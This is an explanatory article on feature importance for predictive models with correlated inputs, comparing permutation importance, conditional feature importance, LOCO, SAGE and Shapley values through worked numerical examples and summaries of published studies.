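# Conditional feature importance with dependent inputs: definitions, graphical-model and information-theoretic estimates, and their cost

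## Feature importance and the trouble with correlated inputs

Feature importance scores measure how much each input of a predictive model contributes to the model's predictions or their accuracy. For example, a model might predict the price of a house from its floor area, number of rooms and distance from the nearest station. Each input is called a feature, and the j-th feature is written $X_j$. The quantity to predict is the target, $Y$, and the model is a function, $f$. Analysts use importance scores to check that a model relies on sensible inputs, to decide which measurements are worth collecting, and to look for clues about the process behind the data. Conditional feature importance measures how much a feature contributes after accounting for what the other features already reveal about it.

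Feature importance scores can be local or global. A local score concerns a single prediction. For example, it might show that floor area added $40,000 to the predicted price of one house. A global score concerns the whole dataset, and might show that the model's average error over all houses would rise by a fifth without floor area. A feature can have a high local score and a low global one. A swimming pool, for instance, may matter a great deal to the predictions for the few houses that have one but hardly affect the average error. Both kinds of score describe prediction, and a high score does not imply that the feature causes the target, as Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) point out in *xplainfi*.

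### Permutation importance

The most widely used global score is permutation importance. The recipe is short:

1. Run the model on rows whose true targets are known, preferably rows that played no part in training, and record the average error.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature across the rows, leaving every other column and the targets where they are.
3. Run the same model, without refitting it, on the altered rows and record the average error again.
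4. Subtract the first error from the second.

In symbols, with $L$ for the loss (the measure of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and truth), $X_{-j}$ for all the features except $X_j$, and $\tilde X_j$ for the shuffled column,

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j})\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(Y, f(X)\big)\right].$$

The result of a single shuffle depends on chance, so analysts usually repeat steps 2 to 4 and average the results. Each repeat takes little compute because it requires new predictions but no retraining.

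Breiman proposed permutation importance in *Random Forests* (2001) as a way to look inside a model that has no readable formula. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the rows. Breiman used the rows left out of each resample, called "out-of-bag" rows, as a test set. He shuffled one variable in those rows, ran them down the tree, and reported the percentage rise in misclassification.

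Breiman's own example, a diabetes dataset, shows the difficulty. Variable 2 had by far the highest importance score, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all the variables. Adding variable 6 to variable 2 lowered the error to 26.4%, but adding variable 8 instead lowered it only to 29.4%. Variable 8 scored well under shuffling because the trees used it, but variable 2 already held much of the same information. Breiman also described the extreme case, in which two variables are identical. Trees then pick each about equally often, and shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, although the second adds nothing to a model that has the first.

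### Rows that could not exist

Floor area and number of rooms are a standard example of dependent features. The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot* uses them to warn against averaging predictions over artificial houses. The table below lists four invented houses, and its last column shows the result of shuffling floor area once.

| House | Rooms | Floor area (m²) | Floor area after shuffling (m²) |
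|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 35 | 120 |
| B | 3 | 70 | 210 |
| C | 5 | 120 | 35 |
| D | 8 | 210 | 70 |

House C now has five rooms in 35 square metres, and house D has eight rooms in 70. Nobody sells such houses, and the model's training data included none.

The shuffled column contains the same four areas, so shuffling preserves the marginal distribution of floor area, which is how floor area varies regardless of the other features. It destroys the conditional distribution, which is how floor area varies among houses with a given number of rooms. For example, the areas of eight-room houses tend to be larger and vary less than those of houses in general. If two features are independent, the marginal and conditional distributions are the same and a shuffled row looks like a real one, but if they are dependent, shuffling produces rows in regions with little or no data, where the model has to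 extrapolate.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue against permutation importance mainly because it makes models extrapolate. For example, if a model includes both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status would produce pregnant men as often as pregnant women. To measure how much damage such rows do, they simulated data in which the target was a known linear function of ten features plus a little noise. Each feature was uniform between 0 and 1. The coefficients were 1 for $X_1$ to $X_5$, 0 for $X_6$, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for $X_7$ to $X_{10}$. The features were independent except for $X_1$ and $X_2$, which had a correlation parameter of 0.9 in half of the experiment and 0 in the other half.

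With no correlation, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked the features correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $X_9$, which has a larger one. Linear regression still ranked the features correctly, because a linear model of a linear relationship extrapolates correctly to impossible rows.

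Hooker and Mentch show the mechanism in the forests with a smaller simulation, where the target depends on $X_1$ alone and an irrelevant $X_2$ is again correlated with $X_1$ at 0.9. The real points lie along the diagonal of a square, and shuffling $X_2$ scatters points over the whole square. A decision tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts the average target of the training points in each. A rectangle covering an empty corner, say large $X_1$ with small $X_2$, must extend to the diagonal to contain any training points, and it may reach the low end or the high end. Some trees therefore predict a target typical of small $X_1$ for a point with large $X_1$. Shuffling $X_2$ then changes the forest's output and raises its error, so the irrelevant feature receives a positive score. Neural networks went wrong differently. The predictions of 100 networks trained on such data agreed near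 the diagonal and diverged away from it. The journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021), gives the same explanation and concludes that permutation methods can vastly over-emphasise correlated features.

Hooker and Mentch also varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000 rows. In the larger samples, the bias from weak correlation disappeared and the bias from strong correlation shrank.

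On real data, the size of the error depends heavily on the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, trained several models on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows, 13 features and house values in thousands of dollars. One model, a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, explained about 92% of the variance on test data. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, gave an importance of about 220, although always predicting the average house value would give a squared error of only 84, the variance of the house values. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling to keep ZN close to values compatible with the other features, its importance fell to about 0.72. The importance of the crime rate, CRIM, fell from about 95 to 0.65. The product terms are probably the cause,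 since a product of two values that never occur together can be far larger than any in training. The random forest was much less affected because its predictions are averages of training targets and so cannot leave the range of the data, but the simulations above show that they can still be wrong enough to distort the importance ranking.

### Reliance spread over near-copies

Dependence can also make important features look unimportant, and here no impossible rows are needed. For a linear model with coefficient $\beta_j$, permutation importance under squared error is

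$$2\,\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j).$$

The formula has a factor of 2 because the real value and its shuffled replacement are separate draws, so their difference has twice the variance of either one. Correlation with other features affects the result only through the coefficients that training happens to produce, since the formula has no correlation term.

Suppose a dataset records floor area twice, once in square metres and once in square feet, with both copies rescaled to variance 1, and the correct total coefficient is 1. Any model that gives weight $w$ to one copy and $1-w$ to the other makes the same predictions for every real house. With $w = 1$ the importances are 2 and 0. With $w = \tfrac12$ they are 0.5 and 0.5, so each copy gets a quarter of the score floor area would get alone, and their sum is half that score. With $w = 3$ they are 18 and 8. The data give no reason to prefer one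 of these models over another. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici therefore report the lowest and highest reliance on a feature across the whole set of models that predict about equally well.

Random forests tend to split importance evenly among correlated features, because each cut in a tree chooses from a random subset of features, so all of the correlated ones get used. This can make every score small. In *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, a forest trained to classify breast tumours reaches 97% accuracy on test data, yet shuffling any single feature lowers accuracy on the training set by at most 0.012. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that none of the features matters. A forest retrained on one feature from each correlated group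 still reaches 97% accuracy.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out the rate of the decline. They took $p$ features with variance 1, each having correlation $c$ with every other and covariance $\tau_0$ with the target, all jointly normal. The best possible predictor then gives each feature the importance

$$I(X_j) = 2\left(\frac{\tau_0}{1 - c + pc}\right)^2.$$

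With $\tau_0 = 0.7$ and $c = 0.5$, this is 0.44 for two features, 0.03 for ten and 0.001 for 62. Simulated forests followed the curve closely. In a companion example, two strong predictors with a mutual correlation of 0.9 initially ranked below four weaker, independent ones. After the selection procedure discarded one of the pair, the other ranked first.

Gregorutti and colleagues wrote that the literature had no consensus on how correlation affects permutation importance. Much of the disagreement arises because experiments hold different things fixed. Hooker and Mentch fixed the coefficients, so correlation could not dilute the correct scores, and the inflation from extrapolation was easy to see. Gregorutti and colleagues fixed each feature's link with the target and studied the ideal predictor, which makes no extrapolation errors, so only the dilution remained. A forest trained on real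 data is subject to both effects, and its scores do not show which is larger.

People who agree on how importance scores are calculated disagree about what the right score is. In *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of wheat kernels from three varieties. One feature, compactness, is $4\pi$ times the area divided by the square of the perimeter, and area and perimeter are also features. The forest gave compactness an importance near zero. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a fault, since compactness alone helps to tell the varieties apart. Their method removes every feature correlated with the one under study, fits one forest with that feature and one without it, and takes the difference in accuracy as the score. Compactness then gets a small positive score, and the scores for area and perimeter rise substantially. They judge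 these results by what is known about wheat, so the test has no independent standard for the correct scores.

Conditional importance goes the other way and would keep compactness at zero. The reason is conditional independence: two variables are conditionally independent given a third set if, once that set is known, neither carries any information about the other. For a feature and the target, given all the other features, this means

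$$P(Y \mid X_j, X_{-j}) = P(Y \mid X_{-j}).$$

A kernel's compactness can be calculated from its area and perimeter, so compactness and variety are independent given those two measurements, even though they are dependent when considered alone. Variables can also be independent when considered alone but dependent given another variable. If the target is whether two fair coins match, either coin alone gives no information about the target, but once the first is known, the second determines it.

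### The Shapley value

Another approach averages a feature's contribution over subsets of the other features, from none of them to all of them. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. For a model, the members are the features. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features whose values are treated as known, and a value function $v(S)$ assigns each coalition a number. The result is a local score if $v(S)$ is the expected prediction for one house given the features in $S$, and a global score if $v(S)$ is the reduction in error over the whole dataset.

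Suppose that for one house, knowing only the floor area moves the expected price $60,000 above the average, knowing only the number of rooms moves it $50,000 above, and knowing both moves it $70,000 above. In thousands, $v(\text{area}) = 60$, $v(\text{rooms}) = 50$, $v(\text{both}) = 70$, and $v$ of the empty coalition is 0. Features can join in two orders:

| Order | Area adds | Rooms add |
|---|---|---|
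| Area first | 60 | 10 |
| Rooms first | 20 | 50 |
| Average | 40 | 30 |

The Shapley values are 40 for area and 30 for rooms, which sum to 70. This total can also be divided into 20 that only area supplies, 10 that only rooms supply, and 40 that either can supply. The Shapley value gives each feature its own part plus half of the common 40. A score that counted only what each feature adds when included last would give 20 and 10, and credit neither feature with the common 40.

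For $d$ features, the same averaging gives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what feature $j$ adds when it joins $S$. The fraction is the share of all $d!$ feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$, because those members can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways and the features after $j$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways.

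The Shapley formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the value of the full coalition minus that of the empty one. Symmetry means that two features get equal scores if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither, so exact copies share equally. The null-player axiom gives a score of zero to a feature that never adds anything. Additivity means that the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores.

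The amount of computation grows with the number of coalitions, because each one needs its own value. Each feature is either in or out of a coalition, so $d$ features give $2^d$ coalitions. Ten features give 1,024, 20 give about a million, and 30 give about a billion. Practical methods therefore sample coalitions or exploit some structure in the model or the data.

Computing each value also requires deciding how to handle the features outside $S$. Most models cannot accept missing inputs, so software fills them in with draws from either the marginal or the conditional distribution and averages the predictions. Marginal draws again produce impossible rows. Borgonovo and colleagues applied SHAP, a widely used family of methods for computing Shapley values of single predictions, to their Boston regression with product terms. For house 63, worth $8,800 and predicted at $6,000, the property-tax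 rate received a value of 448, or $448,000. By efficiency, the values of the other twelve features had to total about −465 to bring the sum back to the prediction. The calculation included a predicted price of about minus one million dollars.

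## What conditional importance measures: three definitions

"Conditional importance" can refer to three calculations. Conditional feature importance (CFI) replaces a feature's values with values sampled conditional on the other features. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) drops the feature and retrains the model. The conditional SAGE value averages what the feature adds to every coalition of the other features. All three account for dependence between features, but they can give the same feature very different scores.

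### The formulas

CFI follows the recipe for permutation importance with one change. Instead of shuffling the column, the analyst replaces each value of $X_j$ with a draw from its conditional distribution given the other features in the same row:

$$\mathrm{CFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j})\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(Y, f(X)\big)\right], \qquad \tilde X_j \sim P(X_j \mid X_{-j}).$$

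A five-room house then gets a floor area that such a house could have. The draw does not use $Y$, so the new value adds no information about the target beyond what the other features carry. Analysts rarely know the conditional distribution, so they usually have to estimate it.

LOCO compares two trained models:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j})\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(Y, f(X)\big)\right].$$

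Here $f_{-j}$ is the model that the same learning procedure fits to data without $X_j$. CFI describes one fixed model, while LOCO also reflects how the learning procedure makes up for the missing feature. Burk and colleagues therefore distinguish three things an importance score can describe: a particular model, a learning algorithm, or the true relationship between the features and the target.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance. When only the features in coalition $S$ are known, SAGE uses the model's average prediction over the conditional distribution of the rest, $f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The value function is the resulting reduction in error compared with always giving the model's average prediction, $f_\varnothing$:

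$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f_\varnothing)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(Y, f_S(X_S)\big)\right].$$

The conditional SAGE value of $X_j$ is its Shapley value for this $v$, the surplus contribution $v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)$ averaged over all orders of adding features. Conditional draws for many features at once are hard to produce, so Covert and colleagues used marginal draws in their experiments. Scores calculated this way are called marginal SAGE.

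### What they equal for the best possible predictor

Under squared error, the best predictor is the average target given the features, $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. When $f = m$, the three scores have simple formulas.

The best predictor without $X_j$ is the average of $m(X)$ over the values that $X_j$ could take given the other features. Its extra squared error is the average squared distance between $m(X)$ and that average, which is a conditional variance:

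$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}\big(m(X) \mid X_{-j}\big)\right].$$

For CFI, the prediction after the swap, $m(\tilde X_j, X_{-j})$, and the original prediction, $m(X)$, are two independent draws from the same conditional distribution. As with shuffled values, their squared difference is on average twice the variance, so

$$\mathrm{CFI}_j = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}\big(m(X) \mid X_{-j}\big)\right] = 2\,\mathrm{LOCO}_j.$$

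In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) define conditional permutation importance as half the rise in error, which makes it equal to LOCO for squared error. The equality may fail for other losses. They note that Hooker's definition omits the half, so published scores under the same name can differ by a factor of two.

The factor shrinks if the predictions are averaged over several conditional draws per row before the error is calculated. With $n$ draws, the rise in error is $1 + 1/n$ times LOCO, or twice LOCO for one draw and 1.01 times LOCO for 100. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, correct for this by multiplying by $n/(n+1)$.

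For conditional SAGE, the value of a coalition is the variance of the best prediction from its members, $v(S) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S])$. LOCO is the increase in $v$ when $X_j$ joins last. Conditional SAGE averages the increases over all joining orders, which gives LOCO a weight of $1/d$, or one twentieth with 20 features. Under log loss, the usual loss for classifiers, the increases become conditional mutual information.

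### An example with a correlation of 0.9

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal with correlation 0.9, and let $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1, independent of both features. The best predictor is $f(x) = x_1$, and its mean squared error is 1. This predictor does not use $X_2$, although $X_2$ has a correlation of about 0.64 with $Y$.

For a linear model, the **permutation importance** of $X_j$ is $2\,\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, which is 2 for $X_1$, whose coefficient is 1, and 0 for $X_2$, whose coefficient is 0.

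**CFI.** Given $X_2$, the feature $X_1$ is normal with mean $0.9X_2$ and variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The difference between the real value and a draw from this distribution has variance $2 \times 0.19$, so the score of $X_1$ is 0.38. The score of $X_2$ is again 0.

**LOCO.** Without $X_1$, the best prediction is $0.9X_2$, whose error is $1 + 0.19$. The score of $X_1$ is 0.19. Without $X_2$, the best prediction is still $X_1$, so the score of $X_2$ is 0. (Reyero Lobo and colleagues begin their theorem with the conditional variance of $Y$, which would give 1.19 because it includes the noise. The conditional variance of $m(X)$, as in Du and colleagues' lemma, gives the right answer.)

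**Conditional SAGE.** Always predicting the average gives an error of 2. Knowing $X_1$, with or without $X_2$, lowers the error to 1, and knowing only $X_2$ lowers it to 1.19. The reductions in error are therefore $v(\{1\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = 1$ and $v(\{2\}) = 0.81$. $X_1$ contributes 1 if it is added first and $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$ if it is added second, for an average of 0.595. $X_2$ contributes 0.81 if added first and 0 if added second, for an average of 0.405.

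When only $X_2$ is known, **marginal SAGE** fills in $X_1$ from its marginal distribution, whose mean is 0. The prediction is then always 0, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$. Feature $X_1$ adds 1 in either order, and $X_2$ adds nothing.

| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | How much worse does this model predict with a value from a random row? |
| CFI | 0.38 | 0 | How much worse does it predict with a value that fits the other features? |
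| LOCO | 0.19 | 0 | How much accuracy would be lost by not measuring the feature? |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.595 | 0.405 | How much does knowing the feature reduce the error, averaged over what else is known? |
| Marginal SAGE | 1 | 0 | How much of the error reduction comes from the model's own use of the feature? |

Both pairs of SAGE values sum to 1, the total reduction in error. Researchers disagree over whether $X_2$, which the model does not use, should get any of that reduction.

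### A low score can mean that a feature is replaceable

Now suppose both features have equal coefficients, with $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, and their correlation rises to 0.99. Each has a conditional variance of $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$ given the other, so each has a LOCO score of 0.0199 and a CFI of 0.0398. Dropping both because their scores are near zero would raise the error by 3.98, which is all the variance the model can explain. If the features are exact copies, their LOCO and CFI scores are 0 whatever the coefficients.

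Du and colleagues also consider a feature that is the square of another, $X_1 = X_2^2$, with $X_2$ distributed symmetrically around zero. If $Y$ depends on $X_1$ alone, both features score 0, because the model can compute $X_1$ from $X_2$, and $X_2$ adds no information about $Y$ once $X_1$ is known.

A simulation by Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, shows the effect in fitted models. The target was $X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5$ plus a little noise, and $X_4$ was a slightly noisy copy of another feature, $X_3$. CFI and LOCO picked out $X_5$ in both a linear model with interactions and a random forest. Ewald and colleagues describe $X_5$ as the only feature associated with the target given all the others. Strictly, $X_4$ is also associated with the target, because $X_3$ does not determine $X_4$ exactly. But the LOCO score of $X_4$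 for the best predictor is only about 0.02, out of an explained variance of about 3.

Whether such scores are too low depends on what the analyst wants to know. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) treats them as substantial underestimates of importance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use house prices to argue that either view can be right. Discounting the overlap makes sense for someone who wants to know what floor area contributes beyond the number of rooms, but not for someone who wants to know which measurements are useful predictors.

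Conditional SAGE avoids the problem because each near-copy comes first in half of the orders, and in those orders it gets credit for the signal that both carry. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, each feature scores 1.99.

### Why a positive Shapley value does not show that a feature is needed

The same averaging gives positive scores to features that add nothing to the rest. In the first example $X_2$ scores 0.405, although $Y$ is conditionally independent of $X_2$ given $X_1$. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give an example with a chain of features, where $X_1$ is standard normal and each later variable is the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1:

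$$X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y.$$

Once $X_3$ is known, the other two features are useless for predicting $Y$. The six possible orders give these surplus contributions:

| Order | $X_1$ adds | $X_2$ adds | $X_3$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
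| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zheng and Raskutti propose using the minimum instead of the average. In this example the minimum is positive only for $X_3$, the one feature that a minimal model needs. Under a condition they call null monotonicity, a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger coalition containing that one. The minimum is then zero exactly when the feature adds nothing given all the others. The condition also reduces computation, because once the algorithm finds an order in which a feature adds nothing, it can skip the orders that place the same features and others before it.

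Zheng and Raskutti derive the condition by assuming that the target causes none of the features and that every conditional independence in the data comes from the structure of the underlying causal graph, not from coincidence or exact cancellation. Their lemma is slightly too strong. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ both influence $X_3$, and $X_2$ influences $Y$, then $X_1$ alone has no value for predicting $Y$. It becomes useful once $X_3$ is known, because $X_1$ and $X_3$ together give information about $X_2$, but it is useless again once $X_2$ is also known. The condition therefore fails for some coalitions, although the conclusion about all the other features still holds.

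Interactions are a more serious difficulty. In the earlier example of two matching coins, each coin adds nothing on its own, so the minimum is zero for both, although both are needed. The second assumption rules this case out, but analysts cannot easily check it. Under squared error, an ordinary product of features causes the same failure. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, consider $Y = ZW + \varepsilon$, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent standard normal features and a third feature, $Q$, is a stand-in for $Z$. If $Q$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $Z$, their formulas give:

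| Measure | $Z$ | $W$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in error from the feature alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.230 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

No feature helps on its own, so the minimum is zero for all three. $Q$ has a positive Shapley value because it can replace $Z$ when $W$ is known and $Z$ is not. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do not count this as an error. They recommend Shapley values for dividing credit among several measurements of the same thing, LOCO for deciding whether one more measurement is worth collecting, and a feature's score on its own for screening or for judging a cheap substitute.

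According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen had already constructed counterexamples in which the Shapley axioms hold but the scores are unsuitable for selecting a subset of features. The null-player axiom guarantees a zero score only for features that add nothing to any coalition, so it does not apply to $X_2$ in the first example, which adds 0.81 to the empty coalition.

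### A framework for comparing the measures

Reviews usually sort importance measures by the way they remove a feature: by changing its values, by averaging over it, or by refitting the model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that this sorting hides what the measures have in common, since half of CFI, LOCO and the last surplus contribution in conditional SAGE fall into three different classes but are the same number for the best predictor. They propose working in three steps:

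1. Define the ideal quantity, called the index, in terms of the true distribution of the data and without reference to any fitted model.
2. Choose a way to estimate it, taking into account computing time and the likely errors of the model.
3. Attach a statistical guarantee, such as a limit on how often irrelevant features appear important.

Any disagreement between LOCO and halved CFI is then an estimation error, whereas LOCO and SAGE may disagree simply because they measure different quantities.

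The minimal axiom requires a feature's importance score to be zero if and only if the feature and the target are conditionally independent given all the other features. LOCO and CFI satisfy it, but conditional SAGE does not. The proofs assume that the target is a function of the features plus independent noise, or the equivalent for classification, and that no feature is an exact function of the others. The noise assumption matters because a squared-error score depends only on the target's average. If a feature affects how widely the target varies but not its average, LOCO and CFI are zero even though the feature and the target are conditionally dependent.

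In simulations, Reyero Lobo and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on 5,000 rows with ten features, where neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.6. The measures that satisfy the axiom gave an irrelevant feature scores near zero, but conditional SAGE gave it a positive one. Measures with the same index also gave similar scores to an important feature. On daily bicycle rental data, the estimates that required refitting varied more from run to run than those that changed the feature's values.

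### What permutation importance can detect

Reyero Lobo and colleagues find that permutation importance also satisfies the minimal axiom. This is surprising because Ewald and colleagues had concluded that permutation importance reflects the unconditional association between a feature and the target and is unsuitable for detecting conditional dependence.

Ewald and colleagues base their warning on a model that is accurate on real rows and inaccurate on impossible ones. Let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$, let $Y$ be independent of both, and let $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. On real data the model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the error from 1 to 3, so its permutation importance is 2 even though it is independent of $Y$. The CFI of $X_1$ is 0, because the only value of $X_1$ consistent with $X_2$ is the real one.

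Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. The best predictor then ignores any feature that adds no information about the target beyond the other features, so shuffling it has no effect. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, $X_2$ has a permutation importance of 0 even though it is associated with the target. In the coin example, each coin has a positive permutation importance although neither is associated with the target on its own. For the best predictor, a permutation importance of zero therefore indicates conditional independence.

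The two groups' proofs are compatible because they describe different models. In practice, the result depends on whether a trained model is close enough to the best predictor on the artificial rows, where no training data constrain it. In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, two near-identical features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, were unrelated to the target, but the fitted linear model contained the terms $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. These cancel on real rows. Shuffling $X_1$ breaks the cancellation and adds about $2 \times 0.36^2 = 0.26$ to a test error of 0.0103. The model explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data, so high accuracy does not rule out the problem. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the effect vanishes as the model approaches the best predictor, and they tested a wide range of models to support the assumption that trained models get close enough. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*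 (2026) also adds a condition for permutation importance that CFI does not need, because shuffled rows can leave the range of the real data.

CFI protects against false positives even when the model is poor. Suppose that in the example with a correlation of 0.9 the trained model is $f(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$, which wrongly relies on $X_2$. Shuffling $X_2$ raises the error by 0.45. Replacing it with a conditional draw raises the error by exactly 0, because $Y$ depends on $X_2$ only through $X_1$, so the altered rows have the same joint distribution as the real ones. Ewald and colleagues prove that a non-zero CFI implies conditional dependence for any model, provided that the conditional draws are correct. The same conclusion from LOCO requires both fitted models to be the best possible. Permutation importance also lacks a fully valid significance test. Reyero Lobo and colleagues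 cite work showing that an ordinary t-test on it produces too many false positives, particularly when correlations are high.

### Giving credit back to correlated features

Some statisticians want a score that correlation does not lower. In a linear model, LOCO is a feature's squared coefficient times its conditional variance given the other features, so Verdinelli and Wasserman divide by that variance to recover the squared coefficient. With a correlation of 0.9, the corrected scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are $0.19/0.19 = 1$ and $0/0.19 = 0$, and two near-copies with coefficients of 1 both score 1. The corrected score is hard to estimate for near-copies, which need the correction most, because the divisor is close to zero and few rows contain copies that differ enough to separate their effects.

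Disentangled feature importance, proposed by Du and colleagues, instead credits a feature for any signal it carries, including signal it shares with other features. The method first transforms the features into independent variables, $Z$. It then calculates LOCO for each new variable, where correlation can no longer lower the score. Finally, it distributes these scores among the original features according to how strongly each one changes with each new variable.

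For correlated normal features and a linear model, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the features are mixtures of two independent standard normal variables:

$$X_1 = 0.847Z_1 + 0.531Z_2, \qquad X_2 = 0.531Z_1 + 0.847Z_2.$$

The best prediction is $X_1$, so the scores of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are $0.847^2 = 0.718$ and $0.531^2 = 0.282$. Multiplying each score by the squared weights and adding the products gives $X_1$ a score of $0.718^2 + 0.282^2 = 0.595$ and $X_2$ a score of $2 \times 0.718 \times 0.282 = 0.405$. These are also the conditional SAGE values, and the two methods agree for any linear model with two correlated normal features.

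They may disagree elsewhere, and the scores depend on the transformation. When the two features are exact copies, Du and colleagues use the shared value as $Z_1$, which gives each copy the full score of 1, whereas the symmetric mixture above gives each copy 0.5. They therefore describe their method as a family of measures, one for each choice of transformation, and advise analysts to report the settings they used.

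Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that the method violates the minimal axiom for the original features and can produce many false discoveries. Du and colleagues accept that a high score does not show that a feature is indispensable. They recommend LOCO and CFI for selecting features and propose their own scores for interpreting a model whose correlated inputs carry the same signal.

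## Whether unknown features should follow the marginal or the conditional distribution

A feature's Shapley value for a single prediction depends on whether the software draws the unknown features from their marginal or conditional distribution. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about which is right.

For the earlier model $f(x) = x_1$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the average prediction is 0 and the prediction at the point (1, 1) is 1. The scores at that point must therefore sum to 1.

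| Known features | Value with marginal draws | Value with conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when $X_2$ alone is known. Marginal draws of $X_1$ then average 0, and conditional draws average 0.9. With marginal draws, $X_1$ adds 1 in either order, so the scores are 1 and 0. With conditional draws, $X_1$ adds 1 if it joins first and 0.1 if it joins second, which gives scores of 0.55 for $X_1$ and 0.45 for $X_2$. (The SAGE values of 0.595 and 0.405 for the same model divide up a reduction in error, not a single prediction.)

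For any linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature $j$ is simply $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, its coefficient times its distance from its mean.

### Credit for features that the model does not use

The main objection to conditional draws is that $X_2$ scores 0.45 although the model ignores it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an extreme case. Two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model is again $f(x) = x_1$. When both features are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Conditional draws give each feature 0.25, while marginal draws give $X_1$ the whole 0.5.

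Their argument for marginal draws is causal. A model is a program, and its inputs cause its output. Changing one input leaves the others as they were, however strongly the corresponding quantities are correlated in the world. An analyst who fixes the inputs in $S$ should therefore draw the other inputs from their usual joint distribution, without regard to the fixed values. In Judea Pearl's notation, the value function is $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, where *do* means setting a variable instead of observing it. Much of the literature therefore calls marginal Shapley values "interventional".

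Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional draws, but their software used marginal draws because they assumed independent features to make the calculation feasible. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal draws correct, rather than the conditional definition, and object to attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating conditional distributions.

They also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated normal data and smartphone sensor data, and found that marginal scores came closer than conditional ones to $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which they took as the correct score. This is the marginal Shapley value itself, so the experiments measure how accurately the software calculates it and cannot show which definition is better.

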